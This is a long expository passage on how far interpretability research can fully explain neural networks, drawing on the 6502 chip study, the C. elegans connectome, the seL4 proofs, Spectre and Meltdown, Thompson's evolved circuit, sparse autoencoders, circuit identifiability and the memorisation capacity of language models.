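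In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, compared neuroscientists to early astronomers, who had plenty of data on the planets but could not explain why they moved until Newton had the concepts of force, mass and gravity. Although he doubts that the chip and the brain are comparable, he agrees that data are necessary but not sufficient. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint about AI models, also concludes that the 6502 study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

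The 6502 can be explained completely, from transistors to gates to instructions, so none of this counts against explanatory reduction. This does support Anderson's point that knowing the lowest level is not enough for people to understand the higher ones. The simulator predicts everything the chip did in the three games, but it was no help in finding the adder. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) therefore treats reverse engineering as a kind of faithful summary, which rules out storing a simulation of the whole system.

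### A worm with 302 neurons

Jonas and Kording thought their chip was closer in scale to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* than to a mouse. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, which biologists can recognise individually from one animal to the next. In 1986 biologists published a map of the connections between these neurons, made by tracing them through electron-microscope images of very thin slices.

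Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, report that the existing map of the worm's nervous system was missing many connections among neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly. They also report that earlier attempts to complete the map had assumed without justification that some neurons were typical of others. They produced a fuller map, but thought that a wiring diagram, though probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, might not be enough.

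An electron microscope shows where two neurons connect but very little about the molecules that determine what the connection does. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 1, and two other neurons, A and B, connect to it. If both connections have strength 1, it fires when either A or B fires. If both have strength 0.6, it fires only when A and B both fire. If A's connection has strength 1 and B's has strength −1, it fires when A fires and B doesn't. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases.

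Simulations therefore often estimate strengths from anatomy. *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, a study from May 2026, measures an electrical junction's strength by how many successive slices it appears in. This is a reasonable guess, but a larger junction does not necessarily have a proportionally larger effect.

The diagram also leaves out signals that do not travel along the mapped connections. Neurons release chemicals called monoamines and neuropeptides, which can reach cells that the releasing neuron does not touch. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016) maps the monoamine signals by identifying which cells make each chemical and which have receptors for it. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) mapped the neuropeptide signals in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. Valverde-Albacete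 (2026), in *Every route counts, but some count more*, models the worm's nervous system as five layers that combine in changing proportions. The original diagram covers two of them, the synapses and the electrical junctions, and leaves out the monoamines, neuropeptides and hormones.

The missing signals can matter a great deal. Researchers at MIT recorded ten neurons as worms moved towards smells they liked and away from ones they disliked, according to a SoylentNews summary of their 2026 study. The neurons became active in a regular sequence as the worm went forward, reversed, turned and went forward again, and one neuron's activity predicted the direction of the turn. When the researchers removed the monoamine tyramine from a neuron called RIM, both the sequence and the worm's navigation largely broke down. This explains a behaviour well by its parts, but the researchers needed recordings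 from living worms, experiments that removed a signal, and a description of what the worm was doing, as well as the wiring diagram.

Nobody has a working copy of the worm in a computer, forty years after its wiring was first mapped. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, conclude that models based on the wiring can reproduce specific behaviours, some with a simulated body. But they say nobody can yet infer what a nervous system does from its structure, and most models leave out chemical signals like tyramine. Recording neurons without disturbing them often fails to determine the values that the wiring leaves unknown, because several different sets of values fit the same recordings.

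Even a model that behaves correctly may explain nothing. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly. The worm's network received signals from the fly's body, and an artificial neural network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. The trained network could compensate for whatever was wrong with the rest of the model. Tuthill and colleagues built this model as a warning that matching an animal's behaviour doesn't require matching its biology. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, it had behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness.

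*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) tested the worm's wiring without a body and also found no special advantage in it. The study used several versions of the wiring diagram as fixed networks and trained only a small output stage to perform various tasks. Networks of the same size with random connections often did better. However, the worm did not evolve to do these tasks, and the results depended heavily on how the networks were set up and which version of the diagram they used.

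The worm is a less clean test than the chip, because a reductionist can blame the failure on missing data. Adding the missing molecules might improve the simulations a great deal. But the chip's record had no such gaps, and even with a perfect simulation of the worm, biologists would be where Jonas and Kording were with Visual6502's simulator. They would still have to find the worm's equivalent of registers and adders, if it has any.

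### Where the chip's record stops

Even the record of the 6502 is complete only if transistors behave as simple switches. One of the instructions that the chip's designers never intended anyone to use makes a register read from and write to the same wires at once, so the result depends on which transistors pull harder. According to a formula in the Visual6502 wiki's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)*, one set of inputs gives 255 on a Rockwell 6502 and 238 on an MOS 6502. Another chip of the same family, with unchanged inputs, gave 70 when cold, then 102, then 110 as it warmed up.

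The Visual6502 wiki's *6502 Unsupported Opcodes* warns that a simulator that always gives the same answer cannot be accurate for such instructions, because real chips differ. A more detailed simulator that included each transistor's strength might explain the variation. Programmers seldom need one, because they can avoid these instructions. As long as they do, they can treat transistors as switches and ignore the temperature.

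### A kernel with a proof

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, did state their assumptions. They wrote a specification of what the kernel should do and proved, with a computer checking every step, that everything its code can do corresponds to something the specification allows. The proof connects two levels of description, as the algebra for the four-bit adder does.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, says the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines for each line of code it covered. It would fill about 3,500 printed pages. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the time spent inventing new tools.

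This is much closer to a complete explanation than anyone has come with a large neural network. The developers can derive the kernel's behaviour from its code for every possible input, without trying the inputs one by one. But unlike interpretability researchers, they knew what the kernel was for, wrote the specification themselves, and designed the kernel so that they could verify it. Even so, the proof was many times longer than the program.

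The original proof assumed that the compiler, the program that translates C into instructions for the processor, worked correctly. seL4's developers have since extended the proof to the translated code on some types of processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

- The hand-written assembly code is correct.
- The code that starts the kernel, about 1,200 lines, leaves it in a proper initial state.
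- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it or run it outside its operating conditions.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, do not overwrite the kernel.

The developers think people could in theory eliminate every assumption on the list, and they have already proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct. But they accept that there will always be "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world", which people have to check by other means. For example, a cosmic ray can change a digit in memory, and no proof about the code will prevent that. In Machamer and colleagues' phrase, the explanation bottoms out in hardware that behaves as expected.

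The developers proved that the kernel follows its specification and that it does not leak secrets from one program to another. The second proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could travel. They know this assumption is false, because the model covers what the kernel stores in memory but not how long operations take.

### What Spectre and Meltdown revealed

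In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that use timing to steal secrets. Both depend on fast processors working ahead instead of pausing. When a program has to check something before it continues, the processor predicts the result and keeps going. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work and restores its earlier values.

Suppose a program has a list of 16 numbers and rejects any request for a position beyond the sixteenth. A Spectre attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts that the check will succeed. The attacker then requests a position far past the end of the list, in a part of memory that holds a secret, say the number 83. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the 83 and uses it to look up entry 83 in a table of 256 entries. Then the check fails, and the processor discards both the 83 and the value from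 the table. But entry 83 is now in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker times how long each of the 256 entries takes to load, finds that entry 83 is the fastest, and so learns the secret.

Meltdown used a similar trick against the operating system. On many Intel processors, an ordinary program could read the kernel's memory because the processor fetched the data before it enforced the rule against reading it.

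Both attacks can work on a processor that follows its specification. The programmers' manual defines what values each instruction leaves in registers and memory, and these were correct. It does not define what remains in the cache or how long a load should take. A proof that a program computes the right values therefore stays valid under Spectre, but a conclusion that nobody can learn the program's secrets may be false. The seL4 developers' separate list of assumptions reflects this difference, since only the proof about secrets needs the assumption about hidden channels.

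A complete record of a system contains the answers to a huge number of questions, but someone has to think of the right question. The makers of these processors had complete designs and knew that the chips ran instructions before completing checks, that discarded work could leave data in the cache, and that programs could measure time. Still, processors with the flaw were on sale for many years before anyone made these attacks public.

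### A circuit that nobody designed

The engineers behind the 6502, seL4 and modern processors all tried to keep each level separate from the ones below. Adrian Thompson wanted to see what would happen without that constraint. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment, first presented in 1996, in which he used artificial evolution to produce a circuit on a real chip.

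The chip was a grid of simple cells that could each perform a logical operation on signals from their neighbours. Software could change both the operations and the connections. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, whose complete configuration was a string of 1,800 binary digits. The circuit had to distinguish two tones, repeating 1,000 and 10,000 times a second, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to measure the tones directly.

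He started with 50 random strings and tested each one on the chip. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. He made the others from strings that tended to perform better, often combining parts of two, and changed a few digits at random. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit seemed to work perfectly, and he let the process run to 5,000. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

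Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that could lead to the output and found that about half the cells and wires were not on one. Next he held cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and left each that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of those had no connected path to the output. One of them sent the result of its operation nowhere, yet the circuit worked very badly when Thompson held that result constant.

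According to the chip's wiring diagram, these cells could not have had any effect. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but did not establish which. He did show that the circuit depended on physical conditions that digital designers try to make irrelevant. It worked over the range of about 10 °C it was exposed to during evolution, but became less reliable when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the configuration into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

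Someone who had all 1,800 digits and knew the logical operation of every cell would therefore have had a complete record of the circuit's logic, but not of the physical effects it also used. The manufacturer had designed the chip at the level of cells, and these effects occurred below that level. Thompson found them through ablation because he also tested cells that, according to the diagram, he could have ignored.

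A trained network has little scope to exploit its hardware in this way, because it runs on digital chips, and its weights normally give almost the same results on another machine. But training, like Thompson's method, selects for measured performance and does not require the network to use its parts as a designer would. People chose neurons, attention heads and layers as the network's units, just as they chose cells and wires as the units of Thompson's chip. Some of the features a network learns are spread over many neurons and so don't match these units. A researcher who explains a behaviour with a circuit of a few components should therefore also test the components she left out.

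## Is there one correct way to divide a network into parts?

If neurons and attention heads are poor units for explaining a trained network, researchers need better ones. Researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to look for better units, and they disagree about whether the features they find are part of the network or artifacts of the method.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder, which uses those strengths to rebuild the activations as $\hat{x}$:

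$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and researchers call the whole list of features a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to reduce

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

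The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using long directions and tiny strengths.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and its activations are (1, 0) for something blue, (0, 1) for something square and (1, 1) for a blue square. The dictionary has a "blue" feature along (1, 0) and a "square" feature along (0, 1), the encoder subtracts 0.05 from each strength, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. For a blue circle, with activations (1, 0), the encoder gives "blue" a strength of 0.95 and "square" −0.05, which becomes 0. The error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a total of 0.0975. Perfect reconstruction would give a higher total, 0.1, so training makes the autoencoder understate each feature slightly.

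Adding a feature that the network does not need can also lower the penalty. Suppose we add a "blue square" feature along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The table gives the penalty for describing a blue square.

| Features used | Strengths | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" and "square" | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| "Blue square" alone | 1.36 | 0.0025 | 0.136 | 0.139 |

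With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn the six basic features, while a larger one learns all nine combinations.

### Larger dictionaries and repeated runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use that example to explain their results. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains only units that do not break down further. To test whether sparse autoencoders find such a set, they trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They also used two existing autoencoders for a Google model with 2 billion weights.

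They then inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now included twice. Leask and colleagues could usually predict the result from the cosine similarity between feature directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 small, features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction.

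By this measure, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features were missing from the smaller dictionary, which had 768. One responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

Many of the other features were finer versions of old ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In an earlier case that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data in ordinary characters, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Still other features resembled several old ones at once. For example, "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square".

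To test whether such features can be split into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features, treating them as if they were activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four entries in a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

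This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. It split a feature for the Android operating system into parts that included Californian cities, which are hardly part of the concept. Splitting "Einstein" into parts also doesn't show whether the network uses it as a single unit. Stronger evidence is that the parts closely matched features in small dictionaries trained directly on the activations. The same layer can therefore be described more coarsely or more finely, and the method gives no reason to prefer one description. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

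The penalty can also leave gaps in general features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with E and another for Einstein. Every mention of Einstein should activate both, but training can reduce the penalty by changing the Einstein feature's direction to also represent the initial E. The general feature then stays inactive for that word. Barez and colleagues list this problem, feature absorption, among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Someone who checked the general feature on a sample of words might miss the exception.

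Even dictionaries of the same size differ if their training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one MLP of Meta's Llama 3 8B and found that runs shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with the penalty described above shared more features between runs than those of a newer design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the network truly uses.

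The disagreement may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

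Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example in which they knew the true features. Different runs found the right subspace but divided it differently. For example, if activations are spread evenly over a flat plane, one run might produce arrows pointing north and east, and another might produce arrows pointing north-east and north-west. The two runs have no arrow in common, but both pairs of arrows describe the same plane. Saxe and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their linear network, whose middle layer they could determine only up to a rotation. In such cases the plane may be a real unit of the network even though the arrows are arbitrary.

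### One small network, thousands of explanations

Better autoencoders might remove some of these problems. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a similar ambiguity without autoencoders, in networks small enough to list possible explanations exhaustively. They borrowed a term from statistics, calling an explanation "identifiable" if it is the only one that passes the tests.

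Their main example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The same problem appears in an even smaller network with weights chosen by hand. Neuron P adds the inputs $A$ and $B$. Neuron Q computes $3-2A-2B$ and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is $6-3P-2Q$.

| A | B | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
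| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To explain this network as a logical procedure, we have to decide which activations count as "on". If the threshold is 0.5 for both neurons, P is on when at least one input is 1, Q is on when at most one input is 1, and the output is 1 when both neurons are on. If the thresholds are 1.5 for P and 2 for Q, P is on when both inputs are 1, Q is on when neither input is 1, and the output is 1 when both neurons are off. Both explanations fit every row of the table.

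An experiment called an interchange intervention can distinguish the two explanations. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an activation with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. When $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 1, Q is 1. Replacing P with 0, its value when both inputs are 0, makes the output 6 − 0 − 2 = 4, which counts as 1. Because P is off, the low-threshold explanation predicts 0, which is wrong. The high-threshold explanation correctly predicts 1 and also passes every other swap of this kind.

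In Méloux and colleagues' network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, more than one candidate passed this test. In one search, they deleted parts in every combination and found 85 circuits that compute XOR by themselves. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In another search, they started with two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match steps to neurons that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each formula.

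Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the numbers, but the effect levelled off after four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

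These counts partly reflect a lenient test. A circuit passed if it worked after the researchers deleted everything else, even if the deleted neurons contributed to the answer in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for what an explanation leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation often still left several that were equally simple. The researchers also consider accepting more than one explanation, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions.

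The experiments weaken Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that an explanation which passes such tests is unlikely to be far from the truth, because many incompatible explanations passed in these small networks. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is stricter, because an explanation has to predict the activations themselves, not just whether they count as on or off.

### When any algorithm fits any network

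In the XOR example, we interpreted each neuron separately. Real networks spread information over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations so that each variable in the proposed algorithm has its own place. They swap values there, then convert the result back into ordinary activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this method is uninformative if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's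 steps in the right order.

If a network's activations differ for every input, they contain enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that make the network give the desired answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Similarly, someone with a long enough codebook could "decode" any text into any message.

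Sutter and colleagues showed this on indirect-object sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the keys. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With complex maps, it fitted Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights almost perfectly. The fit was just as good for untrained models with random weights.

Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, in this case rotations and reflections of the activations. These can find a variable that lies along some direction, but they cannot act as a lookup table. With linear maps, the fit improved as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only once training was complete.

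The restriction depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions. The success of linear probes gives this some support. Storing information this way is also practical because the next layer starts by multiplying and adding. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. They are inclined to accept the hypothesis for their own task, but admit they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the maps may have supplied part of the answer.

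Researchers can check a map without assuming linearity by testing it on unfamiliar inputs. The complex map passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from its training data, so researchers need to choose test inputs that really differ from those used to find the map.

### Clocks and pizzas

Evidence can sometimes decide between two specific explanations. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some did not seem to use the method Nanda and colleagues had described. They named that method the clock, because it adds angles as if moving a hand around a dial, and called the alternative the pizza.

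Both methods first place the two numbers on a circle. The pizza method then takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all come to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. For example, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

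The two methods therefore predict different scores for a candidate answer $c$. For a single circle, with $w$ as the angle between neighbouring numbers,

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint between the two numbers. On the clock face, it is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 12 and 4, and 0 for 1 and 7. Under the pizza method, the right answer should therefore get a lower score when the numbers are further apart on the circle, whereas under the clock method the distance should make no difference.

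Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed instead of learned. In the fixed-attention network, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the numbers being added. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. This is good evidence against the clock in that network, and checking only whether the sums were right could not have provided it.

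The claim that the standard transformer uses a clock has held up less well. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the two trained networks that Zhong's team had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the inputs to a group's neurons. Plotted along those directions, the inputs formed a filled disc, as the pizza method predicts. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

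McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that the two kinds of network share a more abstract algorithm despite differing in detail. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups identify one. Similarly, if a whole number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. They also revised part of Nanda and colleagues' account, which had described products of waves. They found that neurons in the first layer instead receive the sum of a wave for one number and a wave for the other.

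Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on the level of description, just as two adders can share a rule but handle carries differently. The difference in scores that Zhong and colleagues measured still needs explaining, but the newer results support Olah and colleagues' idea that different networks learn similar parts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of circuits across several designs, whereas Olah's team had only a few vision networks. One design, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, so this exception is closely related to the other results.

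### Dividing the weights instead

Activations are the results of a network's computation, and the weights determine how it computes them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) therefore proposed looking for a network's units in its weights, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) developed another way to find them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a small but complete language model.

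They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A piece measures how far its input points along $v_c$ and outputs that multiple of $u_c$. The sum alone doesn't determine the pieces. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split along the axes,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

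or along the diagonals,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs one piece of the axis split but both pieces of the diagonal split. Bushnaq and colleagues' method favours splits in which each input needs only a few pieces, so it would produce the axis split here.

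They also require that the pieces an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, or partly removed, without changing the output. This is stricter than removing all of them at once. If one piece adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does. During training, the method searches for the removals that do the most damage and adjusts the pieces to withstand them. The 85 XOR circuits had to pass only the easier test of removing everything outside the circuit at once.

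The model had four layers and 67 million weights. The method produced 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were used, and the model needed about 205 of these at each token. Most of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues examined were active on a recognisable kind of text. In the attention layers, a single piece typically spanned several heads, which supports the suspicion that heads are the wrong units. The researchers used the pieces to trace how the model closes brackets and chooses between words such as "his" and "her". They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and could anticipate the results.

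Weight decomposition reportedly produces less feature splitting than transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what a layer does. Earlier versions of the method also recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. This test isn't possible with language models because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

The pieces still fall short of the method's own standard. The model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original when a search for damaging pieces to remove ran for 20 steps, but not when it ran for 160. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along their direction or against it. Keeping only the pieces marked as necessary also made the model's predictions somewhat worse. Bushnaq and colleagues consider pieces that meet all their requirements to be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, if one accepts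 that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### What would show that the units are real

If a network has real units, methods that make different assumptions should find the same ones. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions in the activations, while weight decomposition assumes that mechanisms are simple pieces of the weights. If both methods found the same parts in a language model, regardless of the random starting weights and the number of parts they were set to find, that would be strong evidence that the units are real. Those parts should also pass interchange interventions on unfamiliar inputs. As a control, the same procedure should fail on an untrained network, unlike Sutter and colleagues' complex maps, which succeeded on one.

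The stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found are a step in this direction, but sparse autoencoders could agree because they share assumptions. The evidence from modular addition is more varied, since different research groups found the same few-frequency structure in several network designs. But a task with a single exact rule may leave less room for alternatives than language does. A language model could also have definite units for part of its work and, for the rest, only subspaces that researchers can divide in many equally good ways.

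## How long is a complete explanation, and who could hold it?

Even if researchers agreed on the right parts for a language model, the explanation could be too long for anyone to use. Bushnaq and colleagues split a model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 working parts, and today's largest models are thousands of times bigger.

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers, doubt that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into something a person can grasp without losing the rare cases. They suggest that if a paragraph could explain an advanced model, someone could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem long ago.

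A paragraph is a harsh limit, since people use manuals far longer than they can remember. A reader who replied to Gao's 2025 essay on full reverse engineering considered a looser standard, in which a person has plenty of time to answer any one question about a model and looks up only the relevant details. The reader thought this was unattainable too, because to be certain of the answer, the person has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. For example, the main components of Gao and colleagues' string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine. To guarantee that the model always picks the right closing quote, a person has to show that the other 32 never change the result.

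A guarantee has to cover the whole network, but it can sometimes cover parts we don't understand. Suppose the circuit gives the right quote a lead of 5 points, and a calculation from the weights shows that everything else in the model can change that lead by at most 2. The right quote then wins whatever the other components do. This works only if the calculated limit is smaller than the lead, which researchers have to check case by case.

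### The shortest possible description

Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, gives "shortest description" an exact meaning. The complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that prints it, where $U$ is the computer that runs the program:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The counting argument that Yampolskiy uses, with programs as the shorter strings, shows that fewer than one string in $2^k$ can be shortened by more than $k$ digits. Fewer than one in a million can therefore be shortened by more than 20 digits.

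No program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a string with a complexity above a million bits and print the first one it found. But by definition, no program under a million bits can print that string. In practice, a researcher can show that a string's complexity is low by finding a short description of it, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that the complexity is high.

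The counting argument applies to typical strings, and the weights of a trained network are not typical. A random list of weights would almost never produce a network that writes grammatical sentences. Much of the file also has no effect on what the network does. In the network that adds on a circle, we could reorder the 512 MLP neurons, along with their connections, without changing any output. Recording their order takes about 3,900 bits, which an explanation can leave out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, note that language models stay useful even when engineers round their weights to fewer than two bits each.

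Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for how long a program takes to run, which weakens the claim that a short explanation would give a smaller and more efficient model. A page of code could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but its first move would take longer than a human lifetime. A chess network needs many weights partly because it has to choose moves quickly. Similarly, a large language model might have a fairly short explanation without having a fast, small replacement.

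### What a network has to store

Some of what a language model learns can't be shortened much. No rule generates people's birthdays, so a model that can reproduce a million of them has to store them. Morris and colleagues measured how much arbitrary information a network can hold by training small transformers on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is $2^{11}$, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704.

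Random text contains no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, standard compression can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. With an untrained model, each token takes 11 bits. If training raises the probability of the correct token to one half, the token takes only 1 bit, so the model must have memorised the other 10. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over whole datasets and found that the total grew with dataset size up to a limit. For one model with 6.9 million weights, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough to memorise about 36,000 sequences.

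Across models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra digits held no memorised text. If the same figure applies to a model with 8 billion weights, that model could store

$$\frac{8\times10^{9}\times 3.6}{8} = 3.6\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes}$$

or 3.6 gigabytes. Printed at 3,000 characters a page, this would fill 1.2 million pages. Someone who read a page a minute for eight hours a day would need almost seven years.

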